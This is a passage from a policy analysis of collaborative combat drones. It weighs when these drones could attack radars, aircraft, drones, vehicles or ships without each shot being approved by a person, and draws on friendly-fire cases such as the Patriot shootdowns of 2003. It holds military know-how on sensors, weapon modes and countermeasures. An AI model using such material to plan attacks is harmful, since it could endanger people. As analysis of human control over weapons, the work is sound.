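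Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, a research group belonging to the Air & Space Forces Association, put more weight on control. In *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, Penney (2022) described CCAs as semi-autonomous aircraft that would still need human interaction to carry out their missions. She wanted pilots to have "assured control" even in fast-moving fights, and she urged the Air Force to plan for lost communications. Those plans could include holding fire, so her study does not necessarily support attacks during jamming.

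Schmitt and Thurnher's legal argument for judging civilian harm before launch would apply better to an isolated radar than to most other targets on land. Even if a weapon is lawful, an air force might be unwise to use it.

### Jamming and decoy work

The case for letting CCAs jam or act as decoys by themselves is much stronger than the case for letting them fire. Modern radars can change frequency from one pulse to the next, thousands of times a second. A person can choose which radar to jam, but only a machine can follow those changes, so the jammer would be useless if a pilot had to approve each adjustment.

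Mistakes with jammers and decoys are also easier to reverse than mistaken strikes. If a drone jams the wrong radar, the pilot can order it to stop and the radar will usually recover at once. A decoy that follows a poor route may get shot down, but it carries no warhead. US policy reflects the difference by exempting autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment from its senior review of autonomous weapons.

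Jamming can still kill people indirectly, for example by cutting off a friendly unit that is calling for help or interfering with an airliner's navigation. Jobe thought a person might have to approve some jamming. A commander could handle most of the risk by limiting the frequencies, power, area and time, and leave the moment-to-moment choices to the drone.

Jamming and decoys would give an air force much of the benefit of autonomy without changing the rule that a human approves missile launches. Without further orders, one drone could lure a radar into transmitting and another could jam it, while a third waited for a pilot's consent to fire. If an air-defence crew kept its radar off for fear of attack, the strike aircraft could pass without anyone destroying the battery.

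### A thirty-minute permission

Suppose a future CCA can carry anti-radiation missiles. A commander plans to send fighters across a defended area at 02:15 and expects the enemy to jam the links between the fighters and the drones. The commander therefore permits two drones to attack one type of tracking radar (Type A) in a 30 km by 30 km box between 02:00 and 02:30. The drones may fire only while the radar is transmitting, and must refer any radar near a listed hospital or school to a pilot. The permission still applies if the link fails.

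| Time | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | Analysts look for friendly, neutral and civil radars in the box | Change the limits or refuse the order |
| 02:00 | The drones enter the box, and one imitates a group of fighters | Call them back or withdraw permission |
| 02:08 | The drones detect an airport radar and ignore it because it isn't Type A | Check the classification on the display |
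| 02:12:00 | A Type A radar switches on, and the drones work out its position | Stop the attack, but only within five seconds |
| 02:12:05 | One drone fires | Nothing reliable |
| 02:12:20 | The radar switches off, and the missile flies on to its last known position | Nothing reliable |
| 02:14 | A camera shows a vehicle under some trees nearby, and the drone asks for instructions | Approve or refuse an attack |
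| 02:19 | Another Type A radar transmits 200 metres from a listed hospital, and the drone holds fire | Approve or refuse after looking at the site |
| 02:23 | Jamming cuts the link | Nothing unless it returns |
| 02:26 | A third Type A radar switches on, and a drone fires | Nothing |
| 02:30 | The permission expires | Decide whether to issue a new one |

People have the most influence before the drones enter the box. During the mission, a pilot can withdraw the whole permission until 02:23. To stop one particular attack, the pilot has only five seconds and must be watching the right display. Calling this supervised engagement just because the display has a cancel button would be misleading.

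The attack at 02:26 is within the order but may no longer serve the order's purpose. If the fighters left the area at 02:20 and won't return that way, destroying the radar protects nobody on this raid. The commander could have set the permission to expire when the last fighter was due to leave.

The hospital rule also depends on how accurately the drones can locate a signal. If a drone measures the direction wrong by one degree, a radar 30 km away may be more than 500 metres from the estimated line, which is farther than the 200 metres between the radar and the hospital. Two drones can reduce the error by combining bearings from different angles and taking several measurements, but this uses up some of the seconds that the permission was meant to save.

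### Silent radars and decoys

Experienced crews defeat anti-radiation missiles by transmitting briefly and then moving. After the radar switches off, a drone has only the radar's last known position. If a commander allows the drone to keep looking for the vehicle with its camera, the software has to recognise the vehicle from images, which it does much less well than recognising a radar signal.

The order in the example avoids this by covering only radars that are transmitting. That makes it safer, but the battery can easily escape attack by switching off its radar whenever it suspects that drones are listening and switching it on again after 02:30. The battery is still suppressed during those thirty minutes, but commanders would have to keep drones in the area night after night to maintain the effect.

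An enemy can also build cheap transmitters that imitate a radar. Suppose a battery has one real Type A radar and three imitations that the software can't tell apart from it. A drone that fires its two missiles at two different transmitters has an even chance of hitting the real one. The drone may also fire at an imitation in a populated place, such as on the roof of an apartment block.

A pilot or intelligence officer would do better only with other evidence, such as satellite pictures or a memory that the same signal appeared yesterday where analysts found no vehicle.

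### Civilians near the site and civil radars

A radar's signal can reveal its type but not what is beside it. A battery's crew may park in a town because the roads are good, because they are defending the town, or because they hope attackers will hold back. The battery remains a military objective, but the commander still has to judge proportionality, and an old map may not show refugees in a nearby sports hall or an ambulance parked next to the generator.

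Some missile batteries therefore suit advance permission better than others. A battery on an isolated headland may still have no civilians near it thirty minutes after an attack is approved, but a mobile launcher moving through a town needs to be checked again before the attack. An order that names only the type of radar would treat both the same way, so protecting civilians depends mostly on the area where the order allows attacks.

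An uncrewed aircraft could also attack a civil radar by mistake. Airports, weather services and ships all use radar, and some of their radars operate at frequencies close to those of military search radars. Tracking radars are easier to distinguish from civil ones, so permission to attack only one type of tracking radar carries much less risk than permission to attack "enemy radars".

Correctly identifying a radar may still not be enough to decide whether to attack it. An airport radar could become a lawful target if it sends its picture to a missile battery, but establishing this requires evidence about where the data goes. Destroying the radar could also endanger passenger aircraft. Software cannot determine the data's destination or the risk to passengers from the radar's signal, so people should decide beforehand, site by site, whether an attack is allowed.

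### Friendly radars and the attack of March 2003

Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed S-300 and Buk missile systems, and Greece, a NATO member, has long operated S-300s. In a European war, software that identified radars only by type could therefore send a missile at an ally or a country helping an ally.

American forces have attacked their own radar even without that complication. On 24 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, the radar of a US Army Patriot battery locked on to a US F-16 near Najaf. The pilot took the radar for part of an Iraqi missile system and fired a HARM at it. The missile injured nobody, and accounts differ on how badly it damaged the radar.

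A radar lock-on often means that a missile will follow, so the pilot had reason to hurry. This was true even if the radar was friendly, because a Patriot had mistakenly shot down a British jet the day before. The HARM then homed on a transmitting air-defence radar, as its designers intended. A person had approved the attack, but had only seconds to decide and had misunderstood the warning.

Whether a pre-authorised drone would have made the same mistake depends on its orders. A drone permitted to attack only one type of Soviet-designed radar would probably have held fire, since the Patriot's signal is different. A drone told to protect its formation from any radar that locked on would have fired, perhaps faster than the pilot did. Permission to attack only a narrow target type is therefore safer in this respect than permission to fire in self-defence, even though self-defence sounds more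 cautious.

A list of friendly positions could have helped the pilot and would help a drone, but batteries move with an advancing army, so an updated list has to reach the aircraft after every move. A drone that has lost its link would keep using the old list. Jamming is the best reason to approve a drone's attacks in advance, but it would also block the updates that make advance approval safer.

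### Attacks outside the intended war

An anti-radiation missile may land far from the radar it was fired at. On 28 April 1999, a NATO aircraft fired a HARM, one such missile, at a Yugoslav radar, but it hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of Bulgaria. Nobody died. Bulgaria was not in the war and had not yet joined NATO. Later versions of the HARM use satellite navigation to avoid areas that planners have ruled out.

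A drone that searches for targets could cause a similar incident even if its missile works correctly. If it measures a signal from 40 km away and misjudges the distance, it may attack a radar on the wrong side of a border. Forbidding the drone to attack targets in a wide strip along the border would reduce the risk. But the enemy could then put its batteries in the strip, and a commander who wanted to attack one would need a person to check the evidence.

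Some radars inside enemy territory watch for incoming nuclear missiles. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck one at Armavir in Russia. US officials told reporters they were worried about Moscow's response, because damage to such radars could make Russia fear an attack on its nuclear forces. Whether to attack one is a decision for political leaders. Planners can exclude the large fixed radars from the target list by name, but a mobile battery defending a nuclear base may look exactly like one defending a bridge.

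Escalation is the objection that better recognition software would do least to answer. The drone might identify the radar correctly, cause no civilian harm and still start a wider war. Advance permission is most defensible after a large war has begun, when it covers only a narrow class of tracking radars in an area that people have recently checked. It is hardest to defend in the first hours of a crisis, when leaders may still be trying to prevent a war.

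### Current plans for drone wingmen

Published US and NATO plans show that officials are interested in using CCAs against air defences, but the plans include no commitment to let CCAs attack them without human approval.

On 15 September 2026, Lt. Gen. Jason Hinds, who commands US Air Forces in Europe, described to reporters a case in which NATO had to push back an invading force (Harper, 2026, *USAFE boss shares ‘vignettes’ for CCA drone employment in Europe*). The allies would then need to "reduce integrated air defense systems" and perhaps attack the invader's troops. He said some European countries want collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) for these missions as well as defensive ones, and he expected experiments to begin soon, possibly in America first.

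Hinds did not say who would approve the attacks. He said that defending against drones and cruise missiles doesn't always require a human in a cockpit. A person on the ground could still approve every shot.

He also mentioned a recent paper from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a military research centre in Germany that he directs. This was almost certainly *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), published in July with a foreword by Hinds. In its scenario, Russia has attacked the Baltic states and NATO must get past the air defences of Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Several kinds of drone search for targets, jam, suppress air defences and strike alongside crewed fighters. NATO loses many of the drones at first but keeps more of its pilots and expensive aircraft for later raids.

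The Kaliningrad story leaves out who approves the attacks. Elsewhere the paper suggests speeding up attacks with a human either in or on the loop, which would allow supervised engagement. Unlike Anderson's article from the same centre a year earlier, it does not propose taking the human out of the loop.

JAPCC also recommends that NATO define and enforce "Meaningful Human Control" in lethal uses, according to the mission, and settle authority, responsibility and rules of engagement for "autonomous action in contested environments". These recommendations could allow looser control over attacks on a radar than over attacks near friendly troops, but the paper doesn't make that comparison. It is a discussion paper and does not represent NATO policy.

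The US Air Force has decided even less about its next round of CCAs, Increment 2. Gen. Wilsbach said the service had to learn from the first aircraft before making firm decisions, Defense Daily reported. His questions included whether the new type should have more sensors, cost less or be more expendable. Each choice would affect its usefulness against air defences, but he did not say the Air Force had chosen that mission.

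Nine companies that the Air Force has not named were working on concepts for future drones in July, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force could tap up to 6 vendors for second increment* (2026). Col. Timothy Helfrich called these drones "optionally attritable", meaning that a commander could keep them for years or risk losing them when a mission justified it. An attack on a missile battery is an obvious example of such a mission, though Helfrich didn't mention it.

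The engine contracts are another clue to the size of the next CCA. DefenseScoop reported that four teams were designing engines with 1,400 to 1,600 pounds of thrust and two companies were working on engines with 5,000 to 6,000 pounds. The Fury's engine produces roughly 4,000 pounds. An aircraft with one of the small engines would have trouble carrying several HARMs, which weigh about 360 kg each, but it could carry a jammer or serve as a decoy. If the Air Force chooses that size, its next CCA could do a lot to suppress air defences without needing permission to fire a missile.

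## Air combat, missile defence, and attacks on ships and vehicles

Air combat is the first job planned for the new drone wingmen, and its main difficulty is identification. Software can recognise a military radar from the signal it transmits, but an enemy fighter may transmit nothing, and from 60 km away it looks on radar much like any other fast jet. In missile defence, people have so little time to react that armed forces already let some machines fire by themselves. Some missiles that attack ships and vehicles also pick a target after launch, though commanders have not always been willing to use them that way.

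### Identifying a distant aircraft

To identify an unknown aircraft, a fighter pilot usually starts by sending it a coded radio signal. If the aircraft is friendly and its equipment works, its transponder replies automatically. This method, called identification friend or foe (IFF), can only confirm friends. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, or an ally with a dead transponder or the wrong codes.

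IFF uses several codes in parallel. Coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003 had an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). An enemy who overhears an unencrypted reply can copy it, but would need the secret key to imitate an encrypted one.

Airliners answer signals from civil air traffic control with a civil code. A bomber could send one too, so controllers also check whether the aircraft is following a published route and a filed flight plan. That check is least reliable in wartime, when airlines reroute flights at short notice to avoid the fighting.

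The radar echo can also help identify an aircraft. The spinning blades at the front of a jet engine add a rhythm to the echo, which software can compare with those of known engines. This works best when the aircraft is flying towards the radar. It identifies only the type of aircraft, so it can't distinguish friend from enemy when both sides fly the same type.

How an aircraft flies can help to show whose it is. If the crew of a radar aircraft have followed a jet since it took off from an enemy airfield, they have good evidence that it is hostile, unless they lost track of it among other aircraft. Speed, height and heading are weaker clues, because a jet descending towards an air base may be about to bomb it or land.

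A single cause can also produce several misleading clues. Battle damage, for example, makes a friendly jet more likely to lose its transponder and to be off its planned route. A program that treated these as independent signs of an enemy would overestimate the chance that the jet was hostile.

If doubt remains, a pilot can fly close enough to see the aircraft, which gives up the advantage of a long-range missile. Even then the pilot may be wrong. On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 pilots looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, took them for Soviet-designed Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. An American radar aircraft was controlling the fighters at the time.

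On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, allied forces shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the shootdowns to Kuwaiti air defences but did not name a weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. A former Air Force fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested a heat-seeking missile with a small warhead, fired from behind. If so, the attacker was probably close enough to check the target by eye before firing.

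The former pilot also said that pilots usually query an aircraft's transponder and, without a friendly reply, move in for a visual check. The lack of a reply does not justify an attack unless the aircraft also shows hostile intent. "If they're just flying, that's not hostile intent," the former pilot said. An engineer could program the transponder query and visual check fairly easily. Judging intent is harder to program because people rely partly on events that an aircraft's sensors cannot detect, such as an Iranian drone attack that had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

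### Dogfights and combat beyond visual range

DARPA began teaching software to dogfight under its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. In August 2020 a program written by Heron Systems, a small American company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which real sensors cannot provide.

DARPA then moved the software into a real aircraft. According to *The Setup*, an unsigned online account of the programme, some teams trained their programs in many slightly different simulations so that the programs would not rely on the quirks of any one. Others used recordings of real flights to correct the simulated aerodynamics. In September 2023 the software flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, against a crewed F-16 over the ranges of Edwards Air Force Base. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, and DARPA did not publish the score.

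In a close dogfight, the opponent may cross the line of fire for only a second or two, so a pilot who had to approve every shot would often be too late. But the target is already identified, so a person can approve it once, before the fight, and leave the manoeuvring and the timing of shots to the software. The drone would still count as semi-autonomous under the US definition. This arrangement is less reliable in a crowded fight, where the software might lose the opponent behind a friendly jet and start tracking the wrong aircraft.

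Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported in September 2026 that AI-enabled systems routinely fly mock dogfights and that combat beyond visual range is the next step. DARPA is working on that step through its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme. In 2024 DARPA gave BAE Systems $4 million for the first phase, with tests on F-16s before a move to an uncrewed aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA Awards BAE Systems $4 Million* (2024).

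In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, Lt. Col. Patrick Highland, who manages AIR, described a "planned evolution" from single-aircraft to multi-aircraft flights. A further $11.4 million extends the work of another contractor, STR, through 2028. The problems STR must address include combining data from several sensors and coping with uncertainty, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job*. The Eglin testers had already flown one-against-one intercepts at this range, so DARPA's harder task is to get several aircraft to cooperate when none has complete information.

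Long-range combat leaves more time for approval than a dogfight does. If two jets 60 km apart fly towards each other at 300 metres a second each, they will meet in 100 seconds. A pilot who takes 15 seconds to approve a shot lets the enemy come 9 km closer and possibly fire first, but may use the time to get an IFF reply or a report from a radar aircraft. The same pilot would need two minutes to examine eight enemy jets one by one, and would run out of time. Approving whole formations would save time, provided that every aircraft in the formation was hostile.

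The US Navy tried a simpler version of such a battle on 11 December 2025. Two BQM-177As, jets the Navy normally uses as practice targets, flew from the Point Mugu range in California using Shield AI's Hivemind software. According to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft*, a virtual F/A-18 directed the two drones to defend patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter, the drones "responded according to their mission tasking". A flight in August had tested only basic control of a BQM-177A.

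One Navy official said the trial was the first time her team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote operator's sight. The trial was evidence that software could coordinate two real aircraft with simulated ones. But the Navy did not say whether the drones took simulated shots or who would have approved them. The organisers had also decided beforehand that the intruders were enemies, so the drones did not have to distinguish them from airliners or allies.

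Humans will probably approve each attack by the first CCAs. The Air Force promised in July 2026 to leave the decision to fire with a human operator, even though FlightGlobal describes the mission software as responsible for "targeting and air-to-air weapons employment". No official appears to have said that approval will cover an opponent or a formation instead of each shot, but an air force that wanted to use the software's speed could make that change and still have humans select the targets. Commanders could plausibly later pre-authorise attacks in airspace closed to civil traffic and friendly aircraft, where they might already put air defence crews on "weapons free".

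### Defensive weapons that fire automatically

Automatic fire has been normal in missile defence for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the US systems that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) traces the underlying technology to the air defence computers of the 1950s, which combined radar reports for human operators and could later pass updates directly to weapons. Other countries have followed, including Russia, whose AK-630M naval gun is among the close-in weapons in the *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021).

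Navies use Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radars, as a ship's last defence. One radar searches for objects approaching the ship. A computer checks their speed and course, and a second radar follows both the target and the stream of bullets so that the gun can correct its aim. Once a sailor switches Phalanx to automatic, it can do all this and fire without another order, though the sailor can still make it hold fire.

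Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and can engage targets much farther away. Scharre's *Army of None* describes four Aegis settings. In three, a person has to act before a missile leaves the ship, although the computer does more of the preparation in some than in others. In the fourth, called Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any object that meets conditions the crew wrote beforehand, which might cover its speed, height and direction. The captain approves the conditions, and the crew can stop the firing with a switch.

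Navies accepted automatic fire from the Phalanx gun mainly because a missile attack leaves so little time. If a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile flies at 5 metres, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 km away. A missile flying at 900 metres a second then arrives in 31 seconds. It crosses the last 1.5 km, where Phalanx is effective, in less than two seconds. A sailor who waited to see whether the earlier defences had failed would not have time to approve the gun's fire.

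Incoming missiles are also well suited to automated defence. They require a faster decision than almost any other target, but usually a simpler one, because a missile has no crew and few other things fly towards a warship at that speed just above the waves. The ship's officers can switch the automatic setting on during a raid and off afterwards, and they share the danger if they switch it on too late.

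Slower aircraft are less distinctive. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. A person decided to fire. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but sailors reported that it was descending towards the ship. Ding (2024) partly blames how procurement officials and contractors had chosen to develop the software, though he accepts that human error contributed too. An automatic system might not have fired on the airliner if its conditions for firing were well written, but it might have fired on every airliner that came close if they were badly written.

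In December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 preparing to land on an aircraft carrier. Associated Press' *2 US Navy pilots shot down over Red Sea* (2024) described the incident as apparent friendly fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine later wrote that the cruiser's crew had misidentified the jet as a threat while US forces were fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. Aircraft returning to a carrier have to fly towards friendly warships, so the jet's direction of flight was poor evidence that it was hostile.

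### Patriot's two friendly-fire shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's main long-range air and missile defence system. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an Army psychologist. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

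Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few innocent objects fly there, and a missed warhead would have done enormous damage. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft. The Army at first told its crews not to use the automatic mode, but they used it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles came too fast for people to control each step. Hawley writes that the apparent success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the risks, and a member of the Army's later inquiry told him he had predicted what happened in Iraq.

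In March 2003 a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The jet had begun to descend, and the Patriot's computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile flying towards the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, received no reply, and fired, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence found that several safeguards had failed together. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the other way to recognise the jet. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about the surrounding airspace.

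The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was also too broad. Programmers had based it on the many types used worldwide, but the battery only needed to recognise those that Iraq might have. A narrower description would have been less likely to fit a jet coming in to land. The inquiry added that if the battery's crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

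It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The British inquiry says they had about a minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry agreed that they had obeyed the rules of engagement but considered the rules too weak.

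Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. About ten days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare for an attack and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptor switched on its radar to look for the ballistic missile, but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

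The standby rule was meant to give people a second look. It failed because one order did two things and the officer intended only one. A drone wingman could have the same flaw if a command such as "defend this area" both sent the aircraft there and allowed it to shoot. Designers can avoid this by making permission to fire a separate command and showing the pilot, before that command takes effect, what the drone will be free to do.

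The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, and some 60 Patriot units could detect them. The board said that with so many sorties and units, even a very unlikely error could lead to a shootdown.

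Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or only one in 20,500, but those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US units. To reduce that share to 1 per cent with nine real missiles to engage, Patriot could have shot down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 flights. As with the bombers in the earlier example, the share of mistakes was high more because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy targets than because of the error rate.

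The board called the system's operating rules "largely automatic" and a poor match for conditions in Iraq. It recommended more operator control, better IFF and better data sharing between air defence systems. The Army also tried new software and a coordination centre at battalion headquarters. In a 2006 test, Hawley still found that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were "all-too-frequent".

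After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and refused to let Patriot units fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. That would have prevented many mistakes, but Hawley points out that the procedure is often too slow to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after that, so the episode doesn't show that approving each attack works in missile defence.

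### Drones that hunt other drones

One-way attack drones, which explode on their targets, give defenders more time than missiles do. An Iranian Shahed-type drone flies at about 180 km/h, so if radar detects it 100 km from a city, it will take more than half an hour to arrive. A CCA flying at 800 km/h could cover 50 km in under four minutes, leaving a person plenty of time to examine the target. The automatic modes of Phalanx and Aegis were justified because crews might have only seconds of warning, but that reason mostly does not apply to these drones.

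A large raid might still justify automatic fire. If 100 drones arrive together and one officer takes 15 seconds to approve each shot, the approvals would take 25 minutes. But each interceptor carries few missiles. A CCA with four would need only four approvals before it returned to rearm, which one pilot could manage. Approval becomes difficult when a single officer directs 20 such aircraft and has to approve 80 shots, though an air force could reduce each officer's load by adding more officers.

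A roaming aircraft also lacks some of the evidence that helps a warship identify threats. Phalanx deals only with objects that come close to one ship. A CCA searching a province may meet light aircraft, rescue helicopters and friendly drones, and it cannot judge them by whether they are flying towards it. The United States modelled its LUCAS attack drone on the Shahed, so a drone's shape may not show whose it is. Ukraine has used crewed propeller planes to shoot down drones, and from a distance such a plane could look like a slow, uncrewed target.

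If the software is right that the target is an attack drone, shooting it down kills nobody in the air, so the mission suits automation better than combat against crewed jets does. The risk to people on the ground depends on where the wreckage and any missile that misses land, so a commander could allow freer fire over the sea or empty fields than over a town. The aircraft that fires is also uncrewed, so it has nobody aboard who could claim self-defence, as a Patriot crew or a ship's company can.

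Peacetime patrols are the least suitable for attacks without human approval. Harper quotes Hinds, who has suggested using CCAs for these patrols in Europe, as saying that Russian incursions over NATO territory so far involve "small numbers". A person can easily approve each shot at so few intruders. A mistake could also bring down an airliner over a country at peace.

Ships and ground batteries are likely to keep using supervised engagement against fast missiles. Current practice supports this, as does Hawley's judgement that ballistic missiles leave too little time for direct human control, although the Defense Science Board wanted operators more involved. US policy also exempts some defensive systems from its senior review. No official appears to have promised or proposed automatic fire for drone-hunting CCAs. Judging by the time available and the traffic nearby, humans seem likely to approve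 each CCA attack at first, with pre-authorised engagement possible during mass raids in areas closed to other aircraft.

### Missiles that search for vehicles

Britain developed the Brimstone missile so that jet crews could stop columns of Soviet-designed tanks without selecting each tank. A crew could instead fire several missiles at an area. Each missile carries a small radar with a wavelength of about 3 millimetres, short enough to show some of an object's shape. The missile compares what its radar detects with a stored description of armoured vehicles and attacks an object that matches. To protect friendly troops on the near side of a certain line, the crew can set the missile to start searching only after it has crossed that line. The missile destroys itself if it finds no target.

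As with the Harpy, the missiles would be selecting the targets if a crew fired them into a valley where they merely expected tanks.

This search mode was of little use to British jets in Afghanistan. The Taliban had no columns of tanks, and their pick-up trucks and motorcycles looked like everyone else's. The rules of engagement also required a person to identify each target. Britain therefore had existing missiles converted to follow a laser as well as their own radar. The jet's crew, or a soldier on the ground, could point the laser at one vehicle in a street, and the missile would home in on the reflection.

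This is good evidence that an air force may pay to put a person back in control when civilians are nearby. It is weaker evidence of a general preference for human approval, because the old mode would have worked badly against those targets anyway. In September 2011, British Tornados reportedly fired a salvo of the older, radar-only missiles at a column of Libyan armoured vehicles in the desert. The same air force used different forms of control within a few years because the targets and their surroundings differed.

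A CCA with Brimstone-like missiles would raise the risk by adding a second machine choice, because the aircraft's software might decide where a column was before the missiles decided which vehicles to hit. If a pilot confirms the column on a camera before the drone fires, the process is close to what the Tornado crews did. Without that check, the missiles could work as designed but search the wrong place.

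Humans will probably keep approving each attack on vehicles near civilians, following the precedent of Britain's rules in Afghanistan. In open desert or during an armoured invasion, a commander might approve an attack on a whole column, as Britain did in 2011. There is no comparable official statement about drone wingmen (CCAs).

### What anti-ship missiles decide for themselves

A warship has a more distinctive signature than a truck, but it can move a long way while a missile is in the air. A missile travelling at 280 metres a second takes 22 minutes to fly 370 km, and in that time a ship at 30 knots can travel about 20 km in any direction. The missile needs either updates on the ship's position by data link or sensors that can find the ship again.

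The American Harpoon, in service since the 1970s, flies towards the target's expected position, switches on its radar and searches. If the crew know only the target's direction, they can let the missile search a larger area and attack a ship it finds there. During an exercise near Hawaii in December 1988, a Harpoon homed on an Indian merchant ship, the Jagvivek, that had strayed into the test range. The missile carried no explosive, but the impact killed a sailor. The Navy had warned ships to stay away, but the Jagvivek had left port before the warning arrived. Attackers may therefore be wrong to assume that an area is clear of other ships.

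Newer missiles are better at telling targets apart. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which US bombers and Navy fighters can carry, has a receiver that detects ships' radars and a heat-sensing camera for the final approach. A person assigns its target before launch. The missile can then change its route to avoid an unexpected radar, pick out the chosen ship from others and aim at a particular part of the hull. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, has described the choice of target as a human decision, which would make the missile semi-autonomous under the US definition.

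The LRASM anti-ship missile searches for one particular ship if the crew photographed a destroyer ten minutes earlier and loaded its description. It could also attack a ship that nobody had seen, if the crew loaded the description of a class of ships and sent the missile to a stretch of ocean. Its sensors make a strike on a merchant vessel less likely than Harpoon's simple radar search did, but they may not help if the enemy ship sails close behind a tanker.

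The United States also had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, which could fly more than 400 km and then search for its target. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s without ever firing it in combat. Crews had found it hard to be sure, at that range, which ship the missile would hit. Greater range had made it harder for humans to choose the target even before anyone proposed taking that choice away from them. A CCA could restore some of that choice by flying ahead and sending back camera images, so a pilot could identify the ship minutes before the attack instead of half an hour before.

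The most likely arrangement is that a human selects the ship or formation and a missile then finds it on its own, which is how manufacturers and armed forces already describe it. Pre-authorised engagement is easier to imagine at sea than against vehicles, because warships are distinctive and large areas of sea hold few civilians. No US official appears to have proposed it for CCAs. A navy that wanted to try it would need current data on merchant traffic and would have to decide what the drones should do if jamming cut off that data.

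## What a human supervisor can do in practice

An officer choosing a warship as the target for a long-range missile can usually take a few minutes. A fighter pilot directing several drone wingmen may have only seconds to judge each target, while also flying a jet and watching for enemy missiles. Human approval prevents mistakes only if the pilot has time to examine the target, information that could reveal an error, and the freedom to refuse. Air forces have published little about how often pilots will have all three, so most of the evidence comes from simulators and laboratories.

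### How many drones per pilot

Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned at a simulation conference on 1 December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected," according to Trevithick. He said pilots need something that, like a mobile phone, is complex inside but simple to use, and that decisions about what to shoot should be "largely intuitive".

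It is sensible to make the controls intuitive, but even with simple controls, it can be hard to tell whether a target is hostile. A pilot who finds the decision to attack intuitive may have stopped checking the target.

The Air Force keeps its planned number of drones per fighter secret, though the numbers officials have hinted at in public have tended to rise. In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, based the plan for 1,000 CCAs on two for each of 500 fighters. By September 2024 he was talking about more than three to five per fighter, Janes reported. In January 2025 Kunkel, by then a major general, said the ratio was "bigger than we thought", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. The same day, the head of Lockheed Martin said an F-35 could already control eight drones. Lockheed makes the F-35, so it has an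 interest in a high number.

Kunkel also said that fairly simple software had reduced pilots' workload enough for them to use the drones effectively. This doesn't contradict Cropsey, because Kunkel was describing how pilots direct the drones, while Cropsey was worried about the person who has to make sense of all the sensor data and decide what to attack. A pilot might send eight drones to a patrol line with a few touches and still be unable to check eight targets.

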